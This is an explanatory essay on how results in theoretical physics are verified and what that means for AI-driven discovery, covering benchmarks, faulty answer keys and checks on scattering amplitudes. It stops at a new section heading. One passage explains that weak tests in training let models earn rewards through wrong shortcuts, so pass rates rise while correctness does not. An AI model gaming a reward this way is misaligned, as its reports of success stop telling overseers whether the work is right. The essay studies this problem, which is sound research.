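# Cheap verification in theoretical physics and what it means for AI discovery

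## What it takes to verify a discovery in physics

Theoretical physicists propose equations for how some part of nature behaves, use mathematics and computers to work out the consequences, and compare the results with measurements made by experimenters. AI systems have begun to do parts of this work, and many people expect AI to make its first major discoveries in theoretical physics and mathematics.

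Theoretical physics is usually thought to suit AI discovery because nobody needs a laboratory to check the results. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, argues that "AI scientists" in experimental fields still have to mix reagents, culture cells and wait for reactions, while mathematics and theoretical physics "face many fewer bottlenecks" because experiments there are cheap, fast and digital. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by more than eighty particle theorists, makes a narrower claim. It describes formal theory, the most mathematical part of the subject, as the natural testing ground for autonomous AI scientists because researchers can generate and validate data there without physical experiments.

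Verification means finding out whether a proposed result is right. Cheap verification uses a check that is fast, inexpensive, repeatable and rarely wrong, and needs little expert time or new data. Whether theoretical physics has such checks depends a good deal on what people want to verify.

A theory in physics is a set of equations together with rules that connect them to what instruments measure. A calculation derives one consequence of the equations, such as how often two colliding particles will bounce apart at a given angle. A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws the same. For example, turning a whole laboratory through ninety degrees does not change the results of its experiments. In a quantum field theory, the basic objects are fields that fill all of space, and particles are excitations of those fields, a little as a note is a vibration of a string. The Standard Model is a quantum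 field theory that covers every known elementary particle and every known force except gravity. Its equations fit on a page, but physicists can rarely solve them exactly, so most calculations are approximations, which causes much of the difficulty in checking results.

### Why a checker matters to AI

An AI system can produce candidate answers far faster than people can read them. With an automatic checker, it can make many attempts and discard the failures. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being right and the checker never errs. After k attempts, the chance of having a right answer is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For small p, this is close to 1 − e^(−pk), the form used in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026). If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, three hundred attempts bring the chance to about 95 percent, but without the checker the user would have no way to tell which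 answers were right.

Xingyang Yu (2026), in *DualityCert*, tried this on dualities, claims that two differently written theories describe the same physics. Yu took 145 damaged claims, asked language models to repair them, and ran a program that tested each repair for inconsistencies. With one try per claim, DeepSeek-Chat produced a repair that passed in 36 of 435 cases over three runs. With up to eleven independent tries, stopping once a repair passed, it produced one in 182 cases. Qwen-Plus's count rose from 30 to 74.

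Those gains are large, but smaller than the formula predicts. At DeepSeek-Chat's single-try rate of about 8 percent, eleven tries should produce a success about 61 percent of the time, but the actual figure was 42 percent. For Qwen-Plus, the formula gives 54 percent, but the actual figure was 17 percent. This is probably because p varies from problem to problem, and a model that has almost no chance on a hard claim gains almost nothing from ten more tries. A checker can help a system make use of a small chance of success, but only if the system has some chance to begin with.

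Checkers also matter in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An automatic checker can score millions of attempts. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a rule of thumb: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks real quality closely, and the score comes in degrees, so that one can rank two imperfect solutions. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five. The list is a useful standard for physics, where it is often easy to run many checks at once but hard to get a score that tracks real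 quality.

### What a check costs

It helps to judge a check separately on the time, money and expert labour it requires, and on how often it accepts wrong results or rejects correct ones. A check can do very well on one of these measures and very badly on another.

When people call verification cheap, they usually mean that it is quick. In web research, checking an answer is quicker than finding one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that one model used about 75 searches and other tool calls to find an answer, and 18 to verify it. But a check that takes seconds can still be the slow step. In the theorem-proving experiments of *RLVP* (2026), the model generated each proof step in milliseconds, and the proof-checking software then took seconds to check it.

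The monetary cost of verification is mostly the cost of computing, which varies enormously across physics. Yu's consistency tests are exact algebra and take so little computing that they can be run thousands of times. Comparing a theory with data from a particle collider takes far more, because it requires simulating the detector. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, estimate that this simulation takes one to ten seconds per collision and that a thorough analysis needs one to ten billion simulated collisions. On a single processor, this would take roughly thirty to three thousand years.

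The expert labour in verification is easy to overlook because it never appears on a computing bill. In *vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz described supervising Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 through a calculation about the debris of electron–positron collisions. After three days the model had a professional-looking twenty-page draft, but the central formula was wrong because it had been carried over from a different physical system. It took Schwartz hours to establish this, and getting the results right took about another week. Once he named the field's standard cross-checks, Claude ran each in around five minutes, where a student might have needed two weeks, and each one exposed errors. Claude had not known which checks to run, so they were quick partly because someone with decades of experience had chosen them. Schwartz also had two other companies' models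 go over the work, and still found places where all three had missed terms. Models have improved since.

Verification can fail by accepting a bad result or rejecting a good one. In a search for new particles, as Grosso and colleagues point out, these errors are claiming a false discovery and hiding a real signal. Reducing one kind of error means accepting more of the other or putting more resources into verification. Asking a language model whether an answer looks right takes very few resources, but it is a poor check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, ranks sources of verification on an eight-step ladder, with formal proof-checking at the top, physical experiments and simulators on the third step, and the model's own judgment at the bottom.

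### Necessary and sufficient tests

A necessary test is one that every right answer must pass, though some wrong answers may pass it too. A sufficient test is one that only right answers pass. Suppose someone claims that 347 × 682 is 236,754. Checking the last digit is a necessary test. The digit has to be 4, since 7 × 2 is 14, so the claim passes, but it is still false because the product is 236,654. Doing the multiplication again, without a slip, is a sufficient test.

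Most quick checks in physics test conditions that a correct result must meet. The units must come out right, a new formula must reduce to the old one where the old one is known to work, and certain numbers must agree between two descriptions of the same system. A result that fails a check is almost certainly wrong, provided the condition really is necessary. Passing shows only that the check hasn't ruled the result out. Yu states that a claim that passes every test gets a certificate that the program found no inconsistency, and that this certificate is not a proof.

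In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often answers that pass a test are wrong. They worked outside physics, on programming and logic problems whose true answers they knew. Their tests never rejected a right answer, but between 20 and 78 percent of the answers that passed were wrong, depending on the problem set.

The spread arises because, when correct programs are rare, even a small fraction of wrong ones passing the tests can outnumber them. On two of the programming sets, CodeContests and TACO, the tests caught similar shares of the wrong programs from the smaller of two models, 91 percent and 88 percent. Yet 21 percent of the passing programs were wrong on CodeContests, and 65 percent on TACO. The difference lies in how often the model was right, which the figures imply was about one program in four on CodeContests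 and about one in sixteen on TACO.

In discovery, right answers are rare. Suppose ten of a thousand proposed theories are right, and a test passes every right theory but rejects 90 percent of the wrong ones. The ten right theories pass along with 99 wrong ones, so a theory that passes has about a 9 percent chance of being right. A second test of the same strength raises this to about half, and a third to about 91 percent. This is how physicists build confidence from weak tests. The arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that a wrong theory that passes one is no more likely to pass the next. Two tests that rest on the same underlying fact therefore provide little more evidence than one.

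Weak tests are more dangerous in training than in search. If a wrong answer earns the reward, training strengthens whatever shortcut produced it, and the pass rate can climb while the share of correct answers does not. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) add in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that the usual rewards depend only on the final answer, which models sometimes get right through wrong steps. To avoid rewarding wrong answers, Xu and colleagues trained only on the rejections and treated every pass as unproven. On average this beat the standard method for both models they tried, so a test that every correct answer must pass can be useful in training even if some wrong answers pass it too.

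Their results are also relevant to using a language model as the checker. When models checked their own solutions to olympiad math problems for errors, they flagged only 9 to 13 percent of the wrong solutions, and about 3 to 4 percent of the solutions they rejected were correct.

### Four questions

When physicists call a result verified, they may mean that they have settled any of these:

1. Does the result follow from the theory?
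2. Is the theory consistent, with itself and with whatever else it has to agree with?
3. Is it true of nature?
4. Does it matter?

In mathematics, a proof is usually enough to verify a result, because it shows that the result follows from axioms that mathematicians rarely dispute. Software such as Lean can check the proof line by line. Physics has no agreed set of axioms. Cornelio and colleagues give the standard example that quantum mechanics and the accepted theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other, so nobody can derive all of physics from one set of axioms. A derivation in physics can be free of errors and still reach a false conclusion if the theory it starts from is wrong.

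Researchers can investigate whether a result follows from its assumptions, and whether a theory is consistent, without any new observation. Checking whether the theory is true of nature always requires observation, although the observation may already be in an archive. Many disagreements about how easy verification is in physics seem to be about which of these questions is being asked.

No one knows how to automate a test of whether a result matters, and a correct result that nobody needed passes every other check. Burtsev and colleagues note that most of the conjectures AI generates are trivial, already known or false, and that human experts still decide which to pursue. They and Schwartz both found that the models of early 2026 lacked "taste", a sense of which questions are worth asking.

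### Mercury's orbit

A calculation from 1915 shows how much the first three questions can differ. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, moves forward. The pull of the other planets explains about 530 arcseconds of this motion per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers had known since 1859 that some of the motion was unexplained, and by 1915 they estimated that part at 45 arcseconds per century, give or take 5. Newton's theory of gravity could explain the extra motion only if there was unseen matter near the Sun. Some astronomers spent decades looking for a planet there, which they named Vulcan.

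In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, the perihelion advances on each orbit by an extra angle, in radians, of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, which sets the strength of gravity, M is the mass of the Sun, and c is the speed of light. The ellipse has a long axis of length 2a, and its eccentricity e measures how far it departs from a circle. For the Sun, GM/c² is about 1.48 kilometres. Mercury's a is 57.9 million kilometres and its e is 0.206. The formula gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or about a tenth of an arcsecond, per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century.

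**Does it follow from the theory?** Anyone with a calculator can redo the arithmetic in a minute, and someone who knows the theory can check the derivation of the formula in not much longer. The formula also passes two quick tests that any correct formula must pass. Its units cancel, as they must for an angle, and if light were infinitely fast, the extra advance would vanish, leaving Newton's answer.

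A wrong theory would also have passed those two tests. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes how Einstein and his friend Michele Besso did the same calculation in 1913 with an earlier draft of the theory. That draft predicts about 18 arcseconds, exactly 5/12 of the later result. A formula with 5/12 of the right coefficient still has the correct units and the correct Newtonian limit.

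Redoing a calculation can also mislead. In the 1913 manuscript, Einstein got 1,821 arcseconds and wrote "independently checked" next to it. The value for the Sun's mass was ten times too large, and since the mass is squared in the form of the equation they were using, the answer was a hundred times too large. The independent check, whatever it was, missed the error. The size of the answer was a better warning, since it was more than three times the effect of all the other planets combined. Besso seems to have traced the error.

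**Is the theory consistent?** Einstein presented the Mercury result on 18 November 1915, a week before the final equations of general relativity. Both versions of the equations give 43 arcseconds because they are the same in empty space, and the space around the Sun is nearly empty. They differ inside matter. There, the earlier version conserves energy only if a quantity that, for ordinary matter, nearly equals its density is the same everywhere, but the Sun is much denser than the space around it. The final version doesn't have this problem. This check can be done with pencil and paper, and no measurement of Mercury, however precise, could have replaced it.

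Einstein gave this kind of argument a lot of weight. According to *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment*, he regarded empirical questions as almost peripheral next to the inner consistency and elegance of general relativity. In a 1952 letter quoted by Janssen and Renn, he wrote that the equations would be convincing even if the three classic observational tests had never supported them. Other physicists have mostly wanted the observations as well.

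**Is it true of nature?** A prediction of 43 is a good match for a measured 45 ± 5, and Einstein needed no new data to check it in 1915. This was a retrodiction, a correct account of measurements that astronomers had made over decades before he proposed the theory. Einstein's part of the work was also quick, partly because he reused the 1913 method, which *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) describes as virtually identical to that of the 1915 paper. The match is more impressive than an ordinary fit to known data because nothing in the formula can be adjusted. Astronomers and physicists had measured every quantity in it for other reasons.

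Matching the perihelion was necessary but still not sufficient to confirm a theory. Paul Gerber, a German schoolteacher, had published the same formula for the perihelion in 1898, deriving it from a quite different and faulty theory in which gravity travels at the speed of light.

A failed prediction would have been no more conclusive. When the draft theory gave 18 arcseconds in 1913, Einstein kept quiet about the number and carried on with the theory for two more years. Janssen and Renn call this perfectly rational. A theory that really predicted 1,800 arcseconds would have been ruled out, but if a theory predicted too little, another cause could have accounted for the rest. He and Besso did look for one, for instance in the Sun's rotation. A mismatch with data rules out a theory only when nothing else could explain the difference, and establishing that often takes the most work.

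The other predictions of general relativity come from the same equations, and physicists can also check those derivations at a desk. Confirming the predictions in nature was much harder. The theory predicts that starlight bends as it passes the Sun, by twice the angle that Newton's theory gives. To test this, British astronomers had to wait for a total eclipse in 1919 and sail to Brazil and West Africa. Their results made Einstein famous, although *Experimental Tests of General Relativity* (2008) dates the definitive demonstration of the full angle to the late 1960s. The theory also predicts that light reddens slightly as it leaves a strong gravitational field. The astronomer Walter Adams announced in 1924 that he had confirmed this. Cornelio and colleagues recount that his measurements and assumptions were both flawed, and that critics held the episode against the theory for decades, even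 though the effect is real. Gravitational waves, which are ripples in space, took longest to confirm. Physicists first detected one in September 2015, a century after Einstein's Mercury paper, using detectors with arms four kilometres long.

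## Calculations within an accepted theory

A calculation is well posed when the theory and the question are fixed and together allow only one right answer. For example, "How far does Mercury's perihelion move in a century, according to general relativity?" is well posed, but "What explains Mercury's orbit?" is not, because whoever answers it is free to change the theory.

Verifying a well-posed calculation means checking whether the result follows from the theory. The quickest way is to compare the result with a reference answer that somebody else has already worked out, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. Producing the reference answer takes nearly all the work and carries much of the risk of error.

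### Fifty problems with known answers

In October 2026, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues) tested five AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a task by themselves, on 50 unpublished problems. The problems come from eleven areas of theoretical physics, including fluid flow, population biology, particle physics and black holes. Without AI, a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring specialty would need much longer.

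Specialists supplied the problems. Some used results from their notes that they had never bothered to publish. More often, they changed the parameters of a calculation from one of their recent papers so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. They held back anything important enough to publish on its own. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, meaning that the techniques are known and the result is new but not pathbreaking.

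Formulas are hard to grade because people can write the same one in many ways and with different symbols. The organisers asked for numbers instead, since a language model acting as judge would add errors of its own. One contributor had originally asked for a formula for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical low-mass particles, turn into photons inside a solid. In the final version, the organisers gave values for the strength of the interaction, the axion's speed and several other quantities, and asked for the rate at two axion masses. They also gave values for irrelevant quantities, presumably so that the inputs would not reveal the formula. Another problem required agents to calculate three areas, B₁, B₂ and B₃, and report B₁ + 10⁵B₂ + 10⁶B₃, divided by a squared distance, to one decimal place, which would be very hard to guess.

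Each agent attempted the whole set twice, on a realistic track with web search and an isolated track without it. On both tracks it could write and run code on a small virtual machine, usually for up to eight hours, with no limit on spending.

| Agent | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without | Cost with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 46 | 46 | $240 |
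| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Codex | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 21 | 26 | $180 for both tracks |

Astra cost about $2.30 a problem, for work that would take a specialist up to a day. The two open-weight models, DeepSeek and GLM, did much worse. Removing web search made little difference to most agents, even on problems that depend on detailed formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of that literature. GLM did better without web search, mainly because in the run with web access it made an early sign error that spread through a set of linked problems.

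The organisers ran each agent only once on each track to save money. A score of 49 out of 50 in a single run is compatible with a true success rate from about 90 percent to nearly 100 percent. Only three problems separate Astra from Opus on the realistic track, and on one of them Opus kept hitting its output limit and returned nothing. Luck could explain that gap, but not the gap between Astra and GLM.

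### The Page time of a black string

One of the problems is to calculate the Page time of a black string, a black hole stretched out along an extra dimension. Black holes slowly give off radiation, and at first the entropy of that radiation rises. If black holes do not destroy information, the entropy has to stop rising at some point, which is called the Page time.

In this setting, physicists can calculate the entropy from geometry, because it is proportional to the area of the smallest surface with a given edge. One candidate surface passes through the horizon to the other side, and its area grows with time. The other stretches from the same edge to a brane, a sheet where the space ends, and its area stays constant. The smaller area determines the entropy, so the Page time is when the growing area equals the constant one.

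The problem is two sentences long and explains none of this. An agent first has to find or remember an earlier paper that solved a similar problem in a five-dimensional spacetime, then rework the equations for four dimensions. These equations have no exact solution and break down at the ends of the range, so the agent needs an approximate series near each end and a numerical method in between. The usual method, called shooting, is to guess an unknown starting value, follow the solution across, measure how far it misses the condition at the far end, and adjust the guess. The agent can then find the time by comparing the two areas. Suvrat Raju, who worked on both the earlier paper and the benchmark, took about a day to adapt the original calculation.

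Astra and Opus got the right number on both tracks. With web access, Gemini and GLM applied the earlier paper's formulas in four dimensions without changing them. Without web access, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek calculated the lengths of curves where the problem needed the areas of surfaces. An expert reading the working would spot either mistake, but it is hard to tell from the final number alone that it is wrong. With a reference answer to compare it against, nobody needed to read the working.

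The only problem that no agent solved gave a curve and asked for a differential equation that produces it, with at most five terms and round coefficients between −1000 and 1000. Anyone can check a proposed equation by solving it and plotting the result over the curve, so the problem hardly needed a reference answer, and the organisers would have accepted any good visual fit. Finding an equation was much harder. The intended one contains derivatives of order 1/5 and 1/3, and a term that depends on the curve's height one unit of time earlier, which stretches the usual meaning of "differential equation". The organisers admit that this may look unfair, but they argue that physicists with messy data often have to relax their starting assumptions too. In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed fractional derivatives and a delayed term, but it did not search thoroughly enough to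 find the numbers.

### Wrong answer keys

The organisers initially marked Astra wrong on several more problems. When they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, all of Astra's answers to these problems turned out to be right.

So the check was only as good as the human answer key, and the bad keys were found because the model's answers disagreed with them. Some errors probably remain, because people tend to recheck a reference answer only when a strong model disagrees with it, and so miss any mistake that the expert and the model share. Shared mistakes should be rare when the answers are long decimals, but some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, so the keys were not entirely independent of the models.

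A month earlier, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had published an audit of six physics benchmarks, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* On four of them, the original grading had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to 250 questions. Physicists reviewed all 250 and found that the question or the reference answer was defective in 143 cases, the grading program had failed to recognise a correct answer in 95, and the model was wrong in 12.

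Some of the mistakes were trivial. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same number. One question asked for an electron's time of flight and offered three options, but gave no distance or speed. Another asked for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), and its reference answer was −√2 instead of 2 − √2. A few seconds' thought would have caught this error, because no cosine is greater than 1 and so the ratio cannot be negative.

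The audit covered only rejected answers, so it could find grading that was too harsh but not grading that was too lenient. Two people independently reviewed 196 of the questions, and on 56 of them they disagreed over whether the question, the grader or the model was at fault. Each of those 56 cases needed a third opinion, even though both reviewers had the question, the answer key, the model's answer and an AI-written review.

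### CritPt and other benchmarks

Faulty answer keys and graders complicate the history of AI in physics. TPBench, from 2025, was an early collection of problems ranging from undergraduate exercises to research. It was followed by the better-known CritPt, which Epoch AI describes as 71 challenges modelled on entry-level research projects and written by more than 50 physicists. Scores were very low at first. The Decoder reported that the top two models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.1, scored 9.1 percent and 4.9 percent. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* now lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the top scorer on the original set, with 35.7 percent.

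Taken at face value, that means the best model still fails almost two-thirds of the time. Ansari and colleagues found a much lower failure rate on a corrected subset of the challenges. CritPt's official reference answers are secret, so specialists worked out their own for 56 challenges. They repaired the wording of 19 and dropped two that they could not repair. One challenge, for instance, had asked for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5 percent on the remaining 54 challenges, compared with its official CritPt score of 32.3 percent.

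The repairs explain little of the difference. On the 56 challenges as originally worded, the model already scored 82.6 percent against the specialists' answers. Ansari and colleagues therefore attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. For example, they let GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, while Artificial Analysis runs the original set without an agent harness, the software that would supply tools. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, as may some of the specialists' answers, since only one person reviewed each challenge. Outsiders cannot determine how much each factor contributes while the official key is secret. Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 of the problem statements, and its Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4 percent. CritPt's makers have since released a revised version. Scores on the original should be given little weight as evidence for or against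 a model's ability.

Even with a correct answer key, a grader still has to decide whether two formulas are equivalent. For *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 75 problems in quantum field theory, each with a formula as its answer. A computer algebra program compared each model's formula with the reference, and a language model judged the cases that the program did not confirm. This procedure marked all 75 of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers correct, but the algebra program alone confirmed only 68 percent of them. If the language model judged correctly, the program missed about a third of the right answers, even though the problems had been designed for this kind of check.

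Liu and colleagues also read the models' working and found that some right answers came with reasoning that did not support them. This hardly matters in a benchmark, where answers are graded against a reference. Research problems usually have no reference answer, so researchers have to trust the derivation or find some other test.

### Checking without a key

An obvious substitute is to run the model again and see whether it gets the same answer. This catches random errors but not errors the model makes consistently. On the repaired CritPt challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 87.5 percent of the time. If its errors had been random, at least one of four attempts would have succeeded on 99.98 percent of the challenges (1 − 0.125⁴). The actual figure was 94.4 percent, so the model failed all four times on about one challenge in eighteen.

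Sometimes it failed in the same way each time. One question from another benchmark required the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams, which physicists use to organise calculations in quantum field theory. All four attempts found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals, 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128. The four matching answers would have looked like strong confirmation. Checking with a second model may help, although in Schwartz's calculation models from three companies all missed the same terms.

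It is much better to compute the same quantity by an unrelated route. Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026), in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, had a problem that allowed this. Cosmic strings are hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe. A loop of cosmic string would vibrate and give off gravitational waves at a series of frequencies, like the harmonics of a musical note. For one simple type of loop, the power in the Nth harmonic is

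P_N = (32Gμ² / π³N²) × I(N, α)

Here G is the gravitational constant, μ is the string's mass per unit length, and the angle α sets the shape of the loop. The difficulty is in I(N, α), an integral over every direction in space of the product f(e₁)f(e₂), where

f(t) = [1 − (−1)^N cos(Nπt)] / (1 − t²)

and e₁ and e₂ are the cosines of the angles between that direction and two fixed lines, which are themselves an angle α apart. When the direction points along either line, one of the denominators is zero. The numerator is zero there too, so the integral is finite, but it is awkward both to compute and to expand in the usual series. Earlier work, some of it also done with AI, had produced partial results. Nobody had an exact formula for every N.

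Brenner and colleagues had Google's Gemini Deep Think propose steps towards a formula while a search program chose which steps to pursue. For each step, the model also had to write short Python code that computed the integral by its proposed method. The program compared the output with a high-precision numerical integration at random values of N and α, and sent any discrepancy back to the model. The search explored about 600 candidates and discarded more than 80 percent of them. Each time the model found a method that worked, the researchers could forbid that method and make the model look for another. They ended up with six methods.

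This check is nearly sufficient. A wrong formula might match the integral at one point by accident, but it is very unlikely to match at many random points to many digits. The check also takes little work, mostly because other physicists had already reduced the problem to an integral that a computer can evaluate. It does not test whether the integral describes real loops, or whether cosmic strings exist.

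The check can also reject correct formulas. Three of the six methods expand f in powers of t, which means adding enormous terms that nearly cancel. For N = 20, the largest terms are around 10²⁶, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so the rounding errors are larger than the answer. One of the three methods breaks down completely at N = 20 for numerical reasons. Some of the discarded candidates failed because of numerical errors like these, not because their algebra was wrong.

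One of the six methods, as first written, was missing a factor of 4j + 1, where j labels the terms of a series. The search did not catch the error, possibly because the program tests the code that comes with a formula rather than the written formula. A researcher later gave the results to a larger version of Deep Think and told it to verify the proofs and look for simplifications. It found the missing factor, then used the corrected method to turn an infinite sum in another method into a finite one.

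For large N, further prompting led to a compact approximation:

P_N ≈ (128Gμ² / π²N² sin²α) × [γ + ln(Nπ sin α) + cos α ln tan(α/2)]

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. One property is easy to check by hand. Because f(−t) = f(t), reversing one of the two fixed lines cannot change the power, so α and 180° − α must give the same answer. In the formula, sin α stays the same, while cos α and ln tan(α/2) both change sign, which leaves their product unchanged. The formula passes, but so would one twice as large. In fact, one line of the published derivation is too large by exactly that factor of two, and the next line silently puts it right. The final formula agrees with the numerical results, and the agreement is better evidence for it than the written derivation.

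The paper's abstract describes the solution as autonomous, which somewhat overstates Deep Think's independence. The researchers started the second session, compared Deep Think's first large-N formula with numerical results, saw that it needed another term, and asked for one. Then they asked whether the resulting series could be summed. They used the numerical check to decide what to ask next. They do not claim that the problem has deep significance for physics.

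The cosmic-string project differed from Schwartz's mainly in how bad candidates were rejected. A program rejected hundreds of them for the cosmic-string integral without a physicist looking at them, while in Schwartz's calculation an expert spent about a week doing that job. The two projects were only a few months apart, so better models are unlikely to account for much of the difference. The cosmic-string group had a second, independent way to calculate the number from the start, whereas Schwartz had to work out which cross-checks to ask for.

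Results on open problems are still mixed. Chandra and colleagues list several recent papers in which experts used agents, including one by Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi that proves an identity about jamming, the point at which a collection of particles packs too tightly to flow. They also cite a nine-loop calculation in particle physics as a well-defined problem that an agent solved on its own. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based agents of the kind that had worked on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made considerably less progress than on the mathematics, and by September 2026 they had not fully solved any of the physics problems.

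## Scattering amplitudes and their built-in checks

Quantum theory predicts only the probabilities of what happens when particles collide. To find one, physicists calculate a scattering amplitude, a complex number whose squared magnitude gives the probability that particular incoming particles produce particular outgoing ones. Amplitudes are probably the best example in physics of results that are easy to check. The direct calculation is often enormous, but the answer is often short, and several quite different tests can expose a wrong one.

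The direct way to calculate a scattering amplitude is to draw a Feynman diagram for each way the particles could interact, turn every diagram into a formula, and add the formulas up. With gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, the number of diagrams grows quickly. At "tree level", the simplest approximation, a process with four gluons needs 4 diagrams, one with six needs 220, and one with ten needs more than ten million. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor proposed that for a large class of gluon collisions the sum simplifies to a single fraction, however many gluons take part. They had good evidence for the formula, and Frits Berends and Walter Giele proved it two years later.

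### The four-gluon formula

A gluon's helicity is positive if it spins one way around its direction of motion and negative if it spins the other way. Suppose gluons 1 and 2 have negative helicity and gluons 3 and 4 have positive helicity. Physicists split the full amplitude into pieces, one for each cyclic order of the gluons. For the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and leaving out constant factors, the Parke–Taylor formula is

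⟨12⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩⟨41⟩)

Each gluon has a spinor, a pair of numbers (a, b) that describes its direction and energy. The bracket ⟨ij⟩ stands for bᵢaⱼ − aᵢbⱼ. It is zero when gluons i and j are parallel, and it changes sign when i and j swap places.

The quickest test is helicity scaling. A gluon's momentum is the product of its spinor and a second spinor, so multiplying the first by a number t and dividing the second by t leaves the momentum unchanged. But the amplitude must be multiplied by t² if the gluon has negative helicity and by 1/t² if it has positive helicity. We can check this by counting labels in the formula. Labels 1 and 2 each appear four times in the numerator and twice in the denominator, which gives t⁴/t² = t². Labels 3 and 4 each appear twice in the denominator and never in the numerator, which gives 1/t².

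With three gluons, scaling fixes the amplitude up to a constant. If the amplitude is ⟨12⟩^p ⟨23⟩^q ⟨31⟩^r, and gluons 1 and 2 have negative helicity and gluon 3 has positive helicity, then the test requires p + r = 2, p + q = 2 and q + r = −2. The only solution is p = 3 and q = r = −1, which gives the three-gluon Parke–Taylor formula, ⟨12⟩⁴/(⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨31⟩).

The scaling test leaves much more freedom for four gluons. In the ratio ⟨12⟩⟨34⟩/(⟨13⟩⟨24⟩), every label appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so multiplying the amplitude by this ratio, or by any function of it, doesn't change the scaling. For example, a formula with the denominator ⟨13⟩⟨32⟩⟨24⟩⟨41⟩ passes the test because each label still appears twice, but it is wrong for this order of gluons.

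The soft limit catches the mistake. When the energy of one gluon goes to zero, the amplitude must turn into the amplitude without that gluon, times a known factor that depends only on the gluon and its two neighbours. For a positive-helicity gluon 4 between gluons 3 and 1, the factor is ⟨31⟩/(⟨34⟩⟨41⟩). Multiplying the Parke–Taylor formula above and below by ⟨31⟩ gives

⟨12⟩⁴/(⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩⟨41⟩) = ⟨12⟩⁴/(⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨31⟩) × ⟨31⟩/(⟨34⟩⟨41⟩)

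The first fraction on the right is the three-gluon formula and the second is the required factor, so the formula passes. Doing the same to the wrong formula gives the three-gluon formula times ⟨12⟩/(⟨24⟩⟨41⟩), which differs from the required factor. For example, if gluons 1 to 4 have the spinors (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 7), each bracket is the difference of two of the numbers 0, 1, 3 and 7. The required factor is then −3/28, while the wrong formula gives 1/42. The wrong formula places gluon 4 between gluons 2 and 1, and is the correct amplitude for the order 1, 3, 2, 4.

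Factorisation tests how an amplitude behaves when an intermediate particle becomes real. During a collision, two gluons can merge into one that soon splits again. This short-lived gluon usually has the wrong energy for its momentum to travel freely. As its energy approaches the right value, the amplitude grows without limit and must factor into the product of two smaller amplitudes, one for the particles on each side of the intermediate gluon. In a fixed order only neighbours can merge, so an amplitude for the order 1, 2, 3, 4 must stay finite when ⟨13⟩ is zero, but the wrong formula becomes infinite there. This second failure adds little to the first, since both come from the same mistake about which gluons are neighbours.

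Gauge invariance is more useful during a calculation than after it. The equations describe a gluon's spin with a polarisation vector, and part of that vector is an arbitrary choice, like the choice of where to measure heights from. Adding a multiple of the gluon's momentum to the vector must leave the amplitude unchanged. The contribution from a single diagram usually does change, so leaving out a diagram or getting a sign wrong will probably make the total change too. A finished formula that contains only brackets has no arbitrary choices in it, so it passes this check automatically whether it is right or wrong.

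The strongest of the usual tests compares a proposed formula numerically with the Berends–Giele recursion, which builds the amplitude for many gluons out of pieces with fewer gluons. The recursion gives the same answer as the Feynman diagrams with much less work. A computer can pick random momenta, run the recursion and check whether the formula agrees to many digits. For a given number of gluons, a wrong formula has almost no chance of passing. A formula for any number of gluons still needs a proof, because a computer can check only finitely many cases.

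### Gluon amplitudes once thought to be zero

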